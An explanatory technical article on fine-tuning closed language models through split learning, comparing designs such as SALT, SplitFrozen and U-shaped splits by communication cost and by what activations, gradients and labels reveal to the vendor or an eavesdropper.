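# Fine-tuning a closed model through split learning: what the server sees, what stays confidential, and what the gradients leak

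## What is split learning, and why use it on a closed model?

Split learning is a way to train a neural network whose layers run on different parties' machines. The client holds private data and runs the first layers, and sometimes the last ones too. The other party runs the remaining layers on a server. During training, the two exchange intermediate values, but neither sends the other its data or layers.

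Split learning comes from MIT. Gupta and Raskar proposed it in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018) for fields such as health care and finance, where organizations often may not share their data. The data holders' supercomputing partner, "Bob", would control the network's design and keep part of its parameters. In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues developed versions for hospitals, including one in which a patient's diagnosis never leaves the clinic.

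Later work applies the same idea to a client who wants to adapt a large model to its own documents and a vendor who sells use of the model but keeps it closed. A model is closed when the client can neither read nor change its weights and architecture. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) lists the usual forms: a proprietary binary, a restricted programming interface, or a network built into special hardware. Part of a closed model can therefore run on the client's device and still be closed.

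### Layers, loss and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on, so a three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for an input x. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. How a layer transforms its input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights.

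Training needs a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, called the label. In a language model, the labels come from the text itself. The model takes in a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the labels are therefore the input text shifted by one token. Anyone who obtains the labels also has nearly all of the training text.

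For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradients, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. The computation at each layer requires only that layer's weights, the activations from the forward pass, and the gradient from the layer after it, so backpropagation can stop on one machine and resume on another.

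A network with one weight on each side shows this. The client computes h = w₁x and the server computes y = w₂h. In this simple version, the client also sends the label t, and the loss is (y − t)². Let x = 3, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and t = 5.

- The client sends h = 6.
- The server gets y = 3 and a loss of 4. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to h, which is 2(y − t)w₂ = −2, and sends that single number back.
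- The client multiplies −2 by its input, 3, and has the gradient for w₁: −6.

If the whole network ran on one machine, the gradient for w₁ would be 2(y − t)w₂x, which is also −6. The client computed it without knowing w₂, and the server never received x. However, a server that knew w₁ could recover x by dividing 6 by 2. Real layers use long vectors and large matrices instead of single numbers, but the chain rule works the same way on them, which is why Gupta and Raskar conclude that split training gives results identical to ordinary training.

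The cut is the point where the network divides, and the gradient at the cut is the derivative that crosses it, −2 in the example. A two-part split has a head on the client's side and a tail on the server's. In a three-part split, the client runs the head and the tail and keeps the labels, while the server runs the trunk between them. This is usually called a U-shaped split because the data path leaves the client and returns.

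### Fine-tuning a model that does not change

Vendors build large models in two stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of general text teaches the model to use language, but few organisations can afford it. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's past answers to customers, until the model does a particular job in a particular way.

Fine-tuning commonly leaves the original weights unchanged, or frozen, and trains a small added module called an adapter. *Menos* (Hu and Li, 2024) writes the adapted model as f(x; θ, φ), where θ is the frozen weights and φ is the adapter's weights. Training adjusts only φ to minimize the loss. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter, trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, while a LoRA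 pair for it, with matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, has about 65,000.

The saving is in memory. When Hu and Li fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, the frozen layers on the server took about 24 gigabytes and intermediate results took another 4. The adapter and the optimiser's records for it took 246 megabytes, roughly a hundredth of what the frozen layers took.

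Freezing a layer stops its weights from changing, but gradients still pass through it. In the small example, the server could keep w₂ fixed at 0.5 and still compute the −2 that the client needs. A client can therefore train an adapter against a model without changing the model itself. Okada and Nishio do this with a system named SALT, where the head and tail are both frozen and the client trains only a small module that corrects the head's output before it goes to the server. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, personalised accuracy on a standard set of images rose from 88.1% to 93.8%. This is a modest test compared with a commercial language model, but the client could not open the head or the tail here either.

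### What each side refuses to hand over

Without split learning, either the customer must send its data to the vendor, or the vendor must release its weights so that the customer can train the model itself. Hu and Li describe both options as unattractive because the data are often sensitive and a vendor that has spent heavily on a model does not want competitors to run it for free. Chen and colleagues add that most customers could not run the whole model even if the vendor sent it. Customers' reluctance extends beyond fine-tuning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that large companies are limiting their use of advanced models for fear of losing intellectual property.

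Split learning divides a model between a client and a server so that each can keep what it wants to protect. For Llama 2, Chen and colleagues put the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors) and the first two of the model's 32 blocks on the client, along with the last two blocks and the output layer. The server holds the 28 blocks in between. The client's hardware then does only a small part of the computation. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this lighter load, along with privacy, as a main reason for the growing interest in the method.

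According to Chen and colleagues, existing split learning frameworks for language models either expect the client to start from publicly available weights or give it pieces of the pre-trained model. The client can then read its own head and tail, and can usually put adapters inside them. With a closed model, it can do neither and has to work on the activations that come out. Results from the open setting therefore apply to closed models only to the extent that they don't depend on that access.

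### The ordinary route in 2026

Customers who fine-tune a closed model today upload their data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The customer prepares a text file in which each line holds an example prompt and the answer the model should give. The file must have at least ten examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with fifty. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a job. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines and returns the name of the customised model, which the customer then calls over the internet. OpenAI keeps the weights throughout and receives the training examples in readable form.

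OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026 it has refused jobs from organisations that had never run one there, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs either. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027.

Google still offers the same kind of service for newer models. Following Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a dataset to Google's cloud storage, ideally with at least 100 to 500 examples, and picks a base model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The "adapter size" setting controls how many parameters the job trains. Both this service and split learning therefore use an adapter, but they differ in where the adapter and the data are held during training.

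On this route, the customer relies on the operator's promises and security practice. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Amazon's Bedrock service uses training data only for the fine-tuning job, shares none of it with third parties and stores none of it after the job ends. Bedrock also sells access to models made by other companies, and AWS bars those companies from the accounts in which their models run, so Amazon stands between the customer and the model's maker. The customer still has to trust Amazon, and the option is limited for Anthropic's models, since the only one listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024.

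Amazon also warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers, and advises customers to filter out confidential material if this is a concern. Split learning does not obviously prevent this, because an adapter that memorises a contract can reproduce it for anyone allowed to query the finished model, wherever the training took place.

As of December 2026, no large vendor of closed models appears to offer split learning. Fine-tuning a closed model this way is a research proposal, and the evidence about it comes from experiments in which the same researchers act as both client and server. The experiments on language models mostly use models like Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

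### Who might be reading the messages

Activations and gradients cross the cut at every training step, and what they reveal depends a good deal on who collects them and what that party already knows.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, running its layers and returning the correct gradients, but it keeps a copy of everything it receives and tries to work out the client's data from it. Chen and colleagues assume this kind of adversary. Their server sees all the activations and gradients the client sends, has full access to the trunk, and may hold other text that resembles the client's. It has "semi-white-box" access to the head and tail, meaning that it knows their architecture and pre-trained weights but not how fine-tuning has changed those weights. They consider it realistic that the server would follow the protocol, because training a language model is expensive and sabotage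 would spoil it. A vendor with paying customers does have that incentive. The client can't detect such an adversary, because every message it receives is correct.

A malicious server breaks the protocol. It might send back gradients for an objective other than the agreed loss, chosen to push the client's trainable layers towards outputs that are easier to decode. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), an early study of attacks on split learning, covers this kind of server. With a closed model, the client would struggle to detect a malicious server, because recomputing the gradients to check them requires the vendor's weights.

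An outside observer belongs to neither party and records the traffic between them. On an unencrypted connection, it would collect the same activations and gradients as the server, but without the vendor's knowledge of the model. Ordinary transport encryption limits it to seeing the size and timing of the messages. Gupta and Raskar suggest that clients encrypt the weight updates they share with one another to protect against a man in the middle, a more active attacker than this observer.

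The client can be an adversary as well, if it uses the exchange to copy the vendor's model.

Gupta and Raskar thought their server would find it extremely hard to recover the data because it did not know the client's weights. A fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) works equally well with its outputs in any order, so a layer with N outputs allows at least N! arrangements. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, a server testing one arrangement a second would need longer than the age of the universe. This estimate applies only to an attacker who tries the arrangements one by one. It also assumes that the client set its first layers at random and trained them in private, but the vendor of a closed model supplies the head and has known its weights from the start.

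## How can a client train part of a model it cannot open?

A client can adapt a closed model by training its own module at the cut, as long as the server returns the gradient at that point. The SALT (split-adaptive lightweight tuning) system from the previous section works this way. Okada and Nishio (2025) introduced it in *SALT*, and the 2026 version of their paper adds further tests. Below, H is the frozen head on the client's device, T is the frozen tail on the vendor's server, and S is the client's adapter between them.

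### One training step

1. The client runs its input x through the head and gets the activations z = H(x).
2. The adapter computes a correction, S(z), and the client adds it to the activations: z′ = z + S(z). The result is the same size as z, so the tail accepts it and the traffic does not grow.
3. The client sends z′. The server computes the prediction T(z′) and compares it with the label y to get the loss L.
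4. The server works backwards through T as far as the cut and sends the client the gradient ∂L/∂z′.
5. The client uses this gradient to update the adapter.

The last step rests on the chain rule. Let θ be the adapter's weights. The head's output z does not depend on θ, so a change in θ affects the loss only through the correction S(z):

∂L/∂θ = (∂S(z)/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z′

The client can compute the first factor because it has the adapter's weights and input. The server sends the second factor, which contains one number for each number in z′. This factor already includes the effect of every weight in T, so the client doesn't need those weights.

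A sealed head only has to run forwards, because its derivatives do not appear in the formula. The client would need those derivatives only to change the head's own weights, which are frozen.

As an example, suppose every input and output is a single number. Let H(x) = 2x, S(z) = az and T(z′) = 0.5z′, where a starts at 0. The loss is half the squared error, ½(T(z′) − y)². Take x = 1.5 and y = 2.

- The head outputs z = 3. The correction is zero, so the client sends z′ = 3.
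- The server predicts 1.5, and the loss is 0.125. The gradient with respect to z′ is (1.5 − 2) × 0.5 = −0.25, which the server sends back.
- The client multiplies −0.25 by z, which is 3, and gets −0.75 as the gradient for a.
- With a step size of 0.1, a rises from 0 to 0.075.

On the next pass the client sends 3.225, the server predicts 1.6125, and the loss is about 0.075. Further steps bring a towards one third, where the prediction is exactly 2. The client never used the 2 inside H or the 0.5 inside T.

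The client could also have found the −0.25 by trial. If it sends 3.01 instead of 3, the loss falls by about 0.0025, which gives almost the same slope. But SALT's activations hold 8,192 numbers per image, so this would take 8,192 extra queries for every image at every step, while the server gets all the slopes from one backward pass. An interface that returns only answers is therefore not enough in practice. The vendor must be willing to run T backwards and return the slopes, so T is a black box only to the client, although Okada and Nishio describe both H and T as black boxes.

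### How well SALT works

Okada and Nishio tested SALT on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained it on all of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, then split and froze it. Their simulated user encountered only five of the classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. They trained the adapter on the 25,000 training images from those classes. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer images of each.

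Retraining the head from scratch and fine-tuning the existing head serve as comparisons, and both require an open head. A second kind of adapter produces all of z′ instead of a correction to z. All results are averages over ten runs, and an epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Epochs | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1% | – | 66.9% | – |
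| Retrained head | 92.4% | 54.0 | 82.4% | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuned head | 92.0% | 26.0 | 88.9% | 39.6 |
| Adapter producing all of z′ | 93.4% | 25.3 | 90.2% | 27.2 |
| Adapter producing a correction | 93.8% | 20.5 | 90.2% | 21.2 |

The adapters beat both methods that had access to the head. Okada and Nishio say the correcting adapter trains faster because the best correction is zero where the original model is already right, while the other adapter has to learn to reproduce the activations. The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite even, because SALT adds three layers and about 443,000 weights to the network, and the fine-tuned model has no extra layers.

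Part of the improvement over the original model probably comes from the narrower task. The original model apparently still chooses among all the classes it knows, since its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 subset (66.9%) is close to its accuracy on the full set (65.7%). An adapter trained on a few classes soon stops causing the tail to predict the others. Discarding answers outside the user's classes would remove some of the same errors without training, but neither version of the paper reports how many.

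The adapter's training images also came from the original model's training set. The experiment therefore doesn't test training on data that is new to the model, as a company's private documents normally would be.

SALT can also adapt to a bad connection. When Okada and Nishio deleted 75% of the activations at random during training and use, accuracy stayed above 90%. The 2026 version also trains the adapter to handle noise that the client adds for privacy.

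### Checking the reported times

The two versions of the paper report the same CIFAR-100 results but describe the subset differently. The 2025 version lists ten classes with 5,000 training images, and the 2026 version lists five classes. The communication times support the 2025 description. Communication took 20.6 seconds per epoch for the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4.2 seconds for the CIFAR-100 subset, about a fifth as long, which is consistent with 5,000 images.

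The times look too short. Okada and Nishio calculated rather than measured them, using the size of the activations and assuming a connection of 80 megabits per second and one transfer in each direction per batch of 128 images. For CIFAR-10, the total of 421.5 seconds implies about 32,800 bits per image.

The actual size can be calculated from the adapter's workload. The adapter performs 28.39 million multiplications per image with about 443,000 weights, so it uses each weight at 64 positions, an 8 by 8 grid. With 128 channels, that makes 8,192 numbers, or 262,144 bits at the usual 32 bits each. The reported time implies only an eighth of that, 32,768 bits. The layer is 32,768 bytes, so Okada and Nishio probably entered bytes into a formula that calls for bits. Sending each number in four bits would also explain the figure, but neither version mentions this.

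With the larger size, communication takes 56 minutes instead of seven, and the whole training run takes about an hour instead of 11 minutes. The time SALT saves over retraining the head hardly changes, falling from 65% to 63%, because the correction multiplies every method's communication time by eight.

### From images to language

The chain rule works the same way in a large language model, but a single adapter at the cut might not be enough. Okada and Nishio leave larger models to future work.

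The labels are an immediate obstacle because SALT's server needs them to compute the loss. The 2025 version assumes that the server already has the labels and the client holds only unlabelled images. That can make sense for images, but a language model's labels are tokens from the training text, so a server that holds the labels also holds the text.

A U-shaped split keeps the loss on the client's side. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, write out the gradient for this arrangement. With A for the head, B for the trunk, s_A for the head's output and s_B for the trunk's output, it is:

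∂L/∂θ_A = (∂A/∂θ_A)ᵀ · (∂B/∂s_A)ᵀ · ∂L/∂s_B

The calculation runs from right to left. The client computes the gradient at the tail's input and sends it to the server. The server backpropagates it through the trunk and returns the result, which the client uses to finish the calculation for the head. With a SALT-style adapter after a frozen head, the adapter's derivative would replace the first factor.

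Putting a closed model's tail on the client's device would require more of the vendor's software. A sealed head only has to run forwards, but a sealed tail would also have to run backwards, taking in the label and returning the gradient at its input. The vendor could build such a program without revealing the weights in readable form. SALT's experiments don't need one because the tail stays on the server.

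It is also uncertain how much one adapter can change. Fine-tuning with LoRA usually adjusts matrices in many layers, whereas SALT changes only what enters the tail. The closest evidence for language models comes from Jin and colleagues, who split four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters into three parts, froze the middle and trained only the two ends. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories rose from 54.3% to 70.9%, compared with 71.1% when they trained the whole model. The largest gap between the two methods on their two sorting tasks was just under three percentage points, with a 14-billion-parameter model.

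So freezing the middle layers reduces performance only slightly on tasks like these. But the client in those experiments trained the existing layers at both ends of the model and could read their weights. A small module placed between layers the client can't read might perform worse, and these results don't show whether it would.

After training, the client still has to send activations to the vendor whenever it uses the adapter, because the adapter works only with the vendor's model. A classifier needs one exchange per picture, but a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through the head, the adapter and the server's layers before the next one can start.

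### Other places for the trainable weights

In *SplitFrozen* (Ma, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each device runs the first one to three layers, all frozen, and sends the activations to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and trains LoRA adapters in them. It sends no gradient back, because nothing on the device changes. This is the easiest design for a vendor of a closed model to offer, since the client needs only a sealed copy of those first layers that runs forwards. But the server needs the labels to compute the loss, and the finished adapter stays on the vendor's machine.

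Ma and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, by training it to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the data spread evenly over ten simulated devices, SplitFrozen reached 76.6% accuracy in one configuration, and a rival that also trained layers on the devices reached 70.8%. With uneven data, the scores were 73.2% and 55.5%. Ma and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the server, which mixes the activations from all the devices before training. A single customer has no other devices to mix with, so the comparison with evenly spread data is more relevant here. They also ran Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics problems, but they report only answers to two questions, without an accuracy figure.

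*SplitLoRA* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative to SALT that puts LoRA matrices in the layers on both sides of the cut. The client trains the matrices in the head, which requires the input to each matrix and the gradient at its output, both of which are inside the head. The client must therefore carry the server's gradient back through the head layer by layer, using each layer's weights. It cannot do this with a sealed head unless the vendor's software does the computation and exposes the results. A client with access to the head can adapt it much more thoroughly than SALT can.

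Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, describe a service in which the client holds none of the model's layers. It offers two calls:

- forward(x, θ) takes an input and the adapter's weights and returns the model's activations.
- backprop(x, θ, g) takes the same input and weights, along with the gradient g at those activations, and returns the gradient for the adapter's weights.

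The client stores the adapter, the labels and a small output layer. It calls the first function, computes the loss with its output layer, and passes the gradient to the second function. It then updates the adapter with any optimiser. The server applies the adapter throughout the model but does not need to store anything between calls. This lets the client use LoRA in every layer of a model it cannot open, which SALT can't do.

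The drawback is that the server receives every input in readable form. In an example from Zmushko and colleagues, a bank trains on public social media pages, and only the financial information it attaches to each page is private. But when a language model trains on a company's documents, the inputs themselves are confidential.

### What the traffic costs

The choice of design also determines what has to cross the network at each step.

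| Design | The client must run backwards through | Client sends | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | its adapter | activations | gradient |
| SplitFrozen | nothing | activations | nothing |
| SplitLoRA | the head | activations | gradient |
| U-shaped split of Jin and colleagues | the head and tail | activations, gradient | activations, gradient |
| Remote calls of Zmushko and colleagues | its output layer | inputs, adapter weights, gradient | activations, adapter's gradient |

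In the first three designs, the server also needs the labels, which the client sends if the server doesn't already have them. The labels are small, but the activations are much larger because each token becomes a vector of thousands of numbers. The gradient at a cut is the same size as the activations there.

In *LLM Optimization Without Data Sharing*, Basubeit, Alenazi and colleagues report how much data passes between the client and server when fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Arabic language model. They used LoRA and trained on customer-service exchanges from X, formerly Twitter. Each batch held eight sequences of 200 tokens, with a little over 5,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, so each transfer carried about 16 megabytes. A two-part split needed 31.25 megabytes per step, and a U-shaped split needed 62.5. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the same doubling.

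Basubeit and colleagues compared ordinary training on one server with six split arrangements and found no statistically significant difference in the final loss. They estimated that training on the server alone with the full set of 2.5 million exchanges would take 225 hours and cost $1,273, compared with 317 hours and $1,895 for a U-shaped split that left two layers at each end with the client. The client could not have fine-tuned the whole model by itself, because that took about 55 gigabytes of memory and its graphics card had 16.

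These estimates assume a connection of nearly five gigabits per second. One pass through the data at eight exchanges per step takes 312,500 steps. Each step transfers 62.5 megabytes, for a total of about 19.5 terabytes. Their cost table lists half that amount, probably because cloud providers charge only for outgoing traffic. On the 80-megabit connection that Okada and Nishio assumed, the transfers alone would take more than three weeks. A customer with a few thousand examples would send far less, but every step would still take over six seconds.

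In *Just Talk Once*, Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) measured the traffic on three smartphones and two small computer boards connected by Wi-Fi. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text with a U-shaped split moved 11.7 gigabytes and took almost 29 hours. They then had the clients send the server the embedding vector of each correct next token, so that the server could compute the loss. This replaced two of the four crossings with one and cut the total to 8.8 gigabytes and 19 hours, with no loss of quality. However, anyone with the model's embedding table can usually turn such a vector back into its token. Geng and colleagues suggest scrambling the vectors with a secret matrix, since otherwise the method gives up the main benefit of the U-shaped split.

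If the client's layers are frozen and all the training happens on the server, the activations for a given text never change. In a second version of their system, Geng and colleagues have each client upload its activations once and disconnect while the server trains on the stored copy. The same method would work for SplitFrozen, but it does not work for SALT, because the adapter and therefore z′ change after every step. A SALT client can store z to avoid running the head again, but it still has to send new activations each time.

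The client and server can also compress what they exchange. *SplitLite* (2026) keeps matching copies of earlier activations and gradients on both sides and sends only a compressed version of what has changed. *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning* (Horikawa and Nishio, 2026) instead replaces the head with a smaller one that has a narrow layer at the cut. This reduced traffic during use by 95% and lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points, but the vendor has to accept a new head and add matching layers on the server.

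## What does each party see?

Moving layers between the client and the server changes what each of them receives. An arrangement that hides the labels from the server may hand it the inputs, and one that hides the inputs may hand it the labels. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities for a closed model:

- In SALT, the client runs a sealed head and its own adapter, and the server runs the tail.
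- With a remote head, the vendor keeps the head as well. The client holds only the adapter, which receives the head's output from the server and sends back a corrected version.
- In a U-shaped split, the client runs the head and tail, and the server runs the trunk.
- With a remote backbone, the server runs the whole pre-trained model, and the client keeps the labels and a small output layer. This is the service with two calls that Zmushko and colleagues describe.

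The table lists what crosses the network in one training step. Both in SALT and when the head is remote, the server computes the loss, so it needs the labels.

| Arrangement | Message | Sender | Receiver | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | corrected activations | client | server | information about the input, altered by an adapter the server doesn't have |
| SALT | labels | client | server | the right answers; for a language model, the text itself |
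| SALT | gradient at the cut | server | client | a little about the tail |
| Remote head | input | client | server | the whole input |
| Remote head | head's output | server | client | how the head responds to a known input |
| Remote head | corrected activations | client | server | how the adapter responds to a known input |
| Remote head | labels | client | server | the right answers |
| Remote head | gradient at the tail's input | server | client | a little about the tail |
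| U-shaped split | head's activations | client | server | information about the input |
| U-shaped split | trunk's activations | server | client | how the trunk responds to known activations |
| U-shaped split | gradient at the tail's input | client | server | information about the private labels |
| U-shaped split | gradient at the head's output | server | client | a little about the trunk |
| Remote backbone | input and adapter weights | client | server | the whole input and the adapter |
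| Remote backbone | model's activations | server | client | how the model responds to a known input |
| Remote backbone | gradient at those activations | client | server | information about the private labels |
| Remote backbone | adapter's gradient | server | client | how to update the adapter, and a little about the model |

### Running the head on the server

If the vendor runs the head, the client must send the input in readable form. The server then has the document before anyone computes a loss or a gradient, and nothing later in the training step can undo that disclosure. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the document, but the server has to decrypt it to run the head. Some cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted inputs, but Okada and Nishio consider them too slow for real-time use on small devices.

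A remote head leaves the adapter's weights with the client but doesn't protect them very well, because the server has both the adapter's input, which it computed, and the adapter's output, which the client returned. In the earlier example with a one-weight adapter, the server would send 3 and get back 3.225. Dividing 3.225 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives the weight, 0.075. A real adapter has hundreds of thousands of weights and changes at every training step, so the server would need many such pairs. But it gets new ones with every example, and the adapter stops changing after training.

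When the backbone is remote, the server sees the input in the same way, and it also sees the adapter, because the client sends the adapter's weights with every call. Only the labels can stay private, but in ordinary language-model training the server knows those too, because each label is the next token of a text it already has.

Some commercial services come close to this arrangement. Fireworks AI's *custom train step* describes a function that runs the model on remote machines and returns the log-probability of each token. The customer's computer then calculates the loss and sends gradients back. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker software the function uses, documents the same sequence. The server needs the target tokens to compute their log-probabilities, so the customer can withhold only the loss function and any private information that goes into it, such as ratings of different answers.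 The gradients may reveal even those ratings. A negative gradient means that a higher log-probability would lower the loss, so the server can use the signs to infer which answers the customer preferred.

### Who learns from a gradient

A party learns something from a gradient only if it could not have computed that gradient itself. In the small network from the first section, the client sent h = 6 and the label t = 5. The server multiplied h by its own weight, w₂ = 0.5, and returned the gradient 2(w₂h − t)w₂ = −2.

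The server learns nothing from the −2, because it calculated that number from h, t and w₂, all of which it already had.

The client knows h and t but not w₂. It can solve 2(6w₂ − 5)w₂ = −2 to get two possible values for w₂, 1/2 and 1/3. One more example would normally show which is correct. The client has therefore learned something about the vendor's model from the gradient.

An outsider on an unencrypted connection would see h and the gradient. If the server had the labels before training began, the outsider would not see t, and would have one equation with two unknowns, t and w₂. If the outsider knew w₂, perhaps because the model was public, they could work out that t is 5.

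Suppose w₂ belongs to the client's tail in a U-shaped split, and 6 is the output of the server's trunk. Only the client knows t, so it computes the −2 and sends it to the server. The server already has the 6 and, as the vendor, it knows the tail's initial weight. If training hasn't changed that weight, the server can solve for t, the private label. Real gradients contain thousands of numbers per token and the tail's weights may have changed, so recovering labels takes more work, but the information reaches the server in the same way.

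The server then backpropagates this gradient through the trunk and sends the resulting gradient to the client. The server learns nothing more from this second gradient, because it follows from the one the client sent and the trunk's weights.

A privacy analysis can easily omit the gradient that the client sends to the server. *LightSplit* (2026), which compresses activations in a U-shaped split, lists what an honest-but-curious server observes during training: the compressed activations, the gradients it returns to clients and its own weights. The list omits the gradient from the client's tail, which the server needs to compute the gradients it returns.

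*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines a system whose original privacy evaluation made a similar omission. It tested only the activations, so it missed a leak in the gradients. To protect its text, the client mixed 32 real rows of activations with 48 decoys in each message. It computed the loss on the real rows only, so the gradients for the decoys were exactly zero. When the client sent the gradients to the server, the zeros identified the real rows in all 4,096 messages captured in each of nine training runs. This did not reveal any words by itself, but it made the decoys useless.

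Gradient attacks matter mainly when the attacker lacks the labels. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a framework for testing such attacks, therefore distinguishes an observer at the cut from a server that computes the loss. Its main attacker sees the activations and gradients but not the labels. A vendor using SALT to train a language model would not need such an attack, because it would already have the text from the labels.

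### A closed head is open to its vendor

A closed model is hidden only from the client, since the vendor built it and can read all of it. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for a proprietary language model split between a client and a server. In this setup, the server has full access to every layer, including those on the client's device and the table that turns tokens into vectors. It can therefore run its own copy of the head on any guess at the client's text and compare the result with the activations it received.

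Freezing the head makes this easier because the vendor's copy of it stays exact throughout training. In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, fine-tuning changes the client's head, so the server's copy is slightly out of date.

In SALT, the adapter is the only part of the client's computation that the vendor doesn't know. Okada and Nishio think this gives some protection, because an outside attacker can't include the adapter when trying to reconstruct the input. It also gives limited protection against the vendor. If the adapter's correction starts at zero, the first activations the client sends are exactly the output of a head the vendor knows. The vendor also has the labels and the gradients that train the adapter, which an outsider may not have.

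Hiding the head's weights makes it harder for an outsider to recover inputs from activations. But if the vendor gives other customers the same sealed head, any of them can run it on text of their choice and record the activations. Without opening the head, they can then use these pairs to train a program that guesses inputs from activations.

### Sizes, timing and repetition

The server can also use the shape of each message to count the documents in a batch and the tokens in each document, because a language model's activations normally arrive as one vector per token. The client could pad short documents to a common length, but in a U-shaped split the gradients might reveal the padding. In a left-to-right model, no real token depends on the padding after it, and the loss ignores the padding, so the padding's gradients are zero, like those of the decoys. If the client's tail is only an output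 layer, the gradients are also zero for any tokens that the client leaves out of the loss. A client that trains only on the answers to questions would then show the server where each answer starts.

An outsider can learn some of this from encrypted traffic because the size of each message generally remains visible. In the Arabic model that Basubeit and colleagues fine-tuned, each token took up 10,240 bytes. An outsider who knew this could estimate that a message of 16.4 million bytes contained about 1,600 tokens. Compression would make the estimate less accurate. When the client later uses the model to write an answer, each new token needs another exchange, so an outsider can count the exchanges to find the length of the answer.

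Less is known about what timing reveals. In their study of decoys, Politis and Pappas list timing among the things the server can observe, but they had no measure for what it leaks. The closest evidence comes from federated learning, in which several parties train copies of a model and share the updates. *FLINT* (2026) infers the architecture of such a model from the metadata of 5G radio signals. It also cites earlier work in which timing exposed information about the size of a dataset. A vendor already knows its own model's architecture, but the size of a customer's dataset may be confidential.

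Training usually passes over the same data several times. In SplitFrozen, an example's activations never change, so the server can count the distinct examples and spot duplicates. In SALT, the adapter changes between epochs, so the repeated messages aren't identical, but the server may still be able to match them.

Repetition also weakens noise added for privacy. If the client adds fresh random noise each time it sends the same activations, the server can average the copies, and the noise shrinks with the square root of their number. SALT needed about 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, and an average over 20 copies has less than a quarter of the noise in a single copy. The changing adapter would make this average less exact. Zmushko and colleagues raise the related concern that a server could combine information from several fine-tuning jobs that a customer runs on overlapping data. They leave this to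 future work.

### When a privacy result carries over to another observer

Experiments often test a different kind of observer from the one a client worries about. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, prove a rule that relates the two. If observer B sees everything observer A sees and has enough computing power to run any attack A can run, then for every attack available to A, B has one that recovers at least as much on average. This is because B can ignore its extra information and run A's attack.

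An attack that works for one observer therefore also works for anyone who sees more. If an outsider can reconstruct a document from the activations in SALT, the vendor can too, because it receives the same activations and also knows the model. If the outsider fails, the vendor might still succeed by using its knowledge of the model. A proof that no attack available to the vendor can recover more than a tenth of the text would also cover the outsider. But a failed experiment doesn't prove such a limit, even for the observer it tested.

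The rule applies to the best attack available to each observer. A particular attack may use more information and still recover less. In one setting that Politis and Pappas tested with *LLM-Attack Suite*, an attack on activations alone recovered 98.89% of tokens, while a different attack that also used gradients recovered 98.72%. An observer who saw both activations and gradients could still have run the first attack.

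The decoy system shows what happens when an evaluation overlooks this rule. Politis and Pappas required that an attack's token recovery rate exceed simple guessing by no more than one percentage point, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. In six runs that also kept the model's quality within their limits, attacks on the activations alone stayed below this threshold, but attacks that also used the gradients sent by the client exceeded it every time. The activation-only test was correct for an observer without access to those gradients, but the server had access to them.

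In one encryption-like scheme that Politis and Pappas examine, the client multiplies its activations by a secret matrix, and the server uses the same matrix to restore the original activations before running its layers. A network observer without the matrix recovered an average of 3.71% of tokens across three sessions, and 5.73% in the worst session. These figures don't measure what the vendor could recover, because its server has the original activations in memory.

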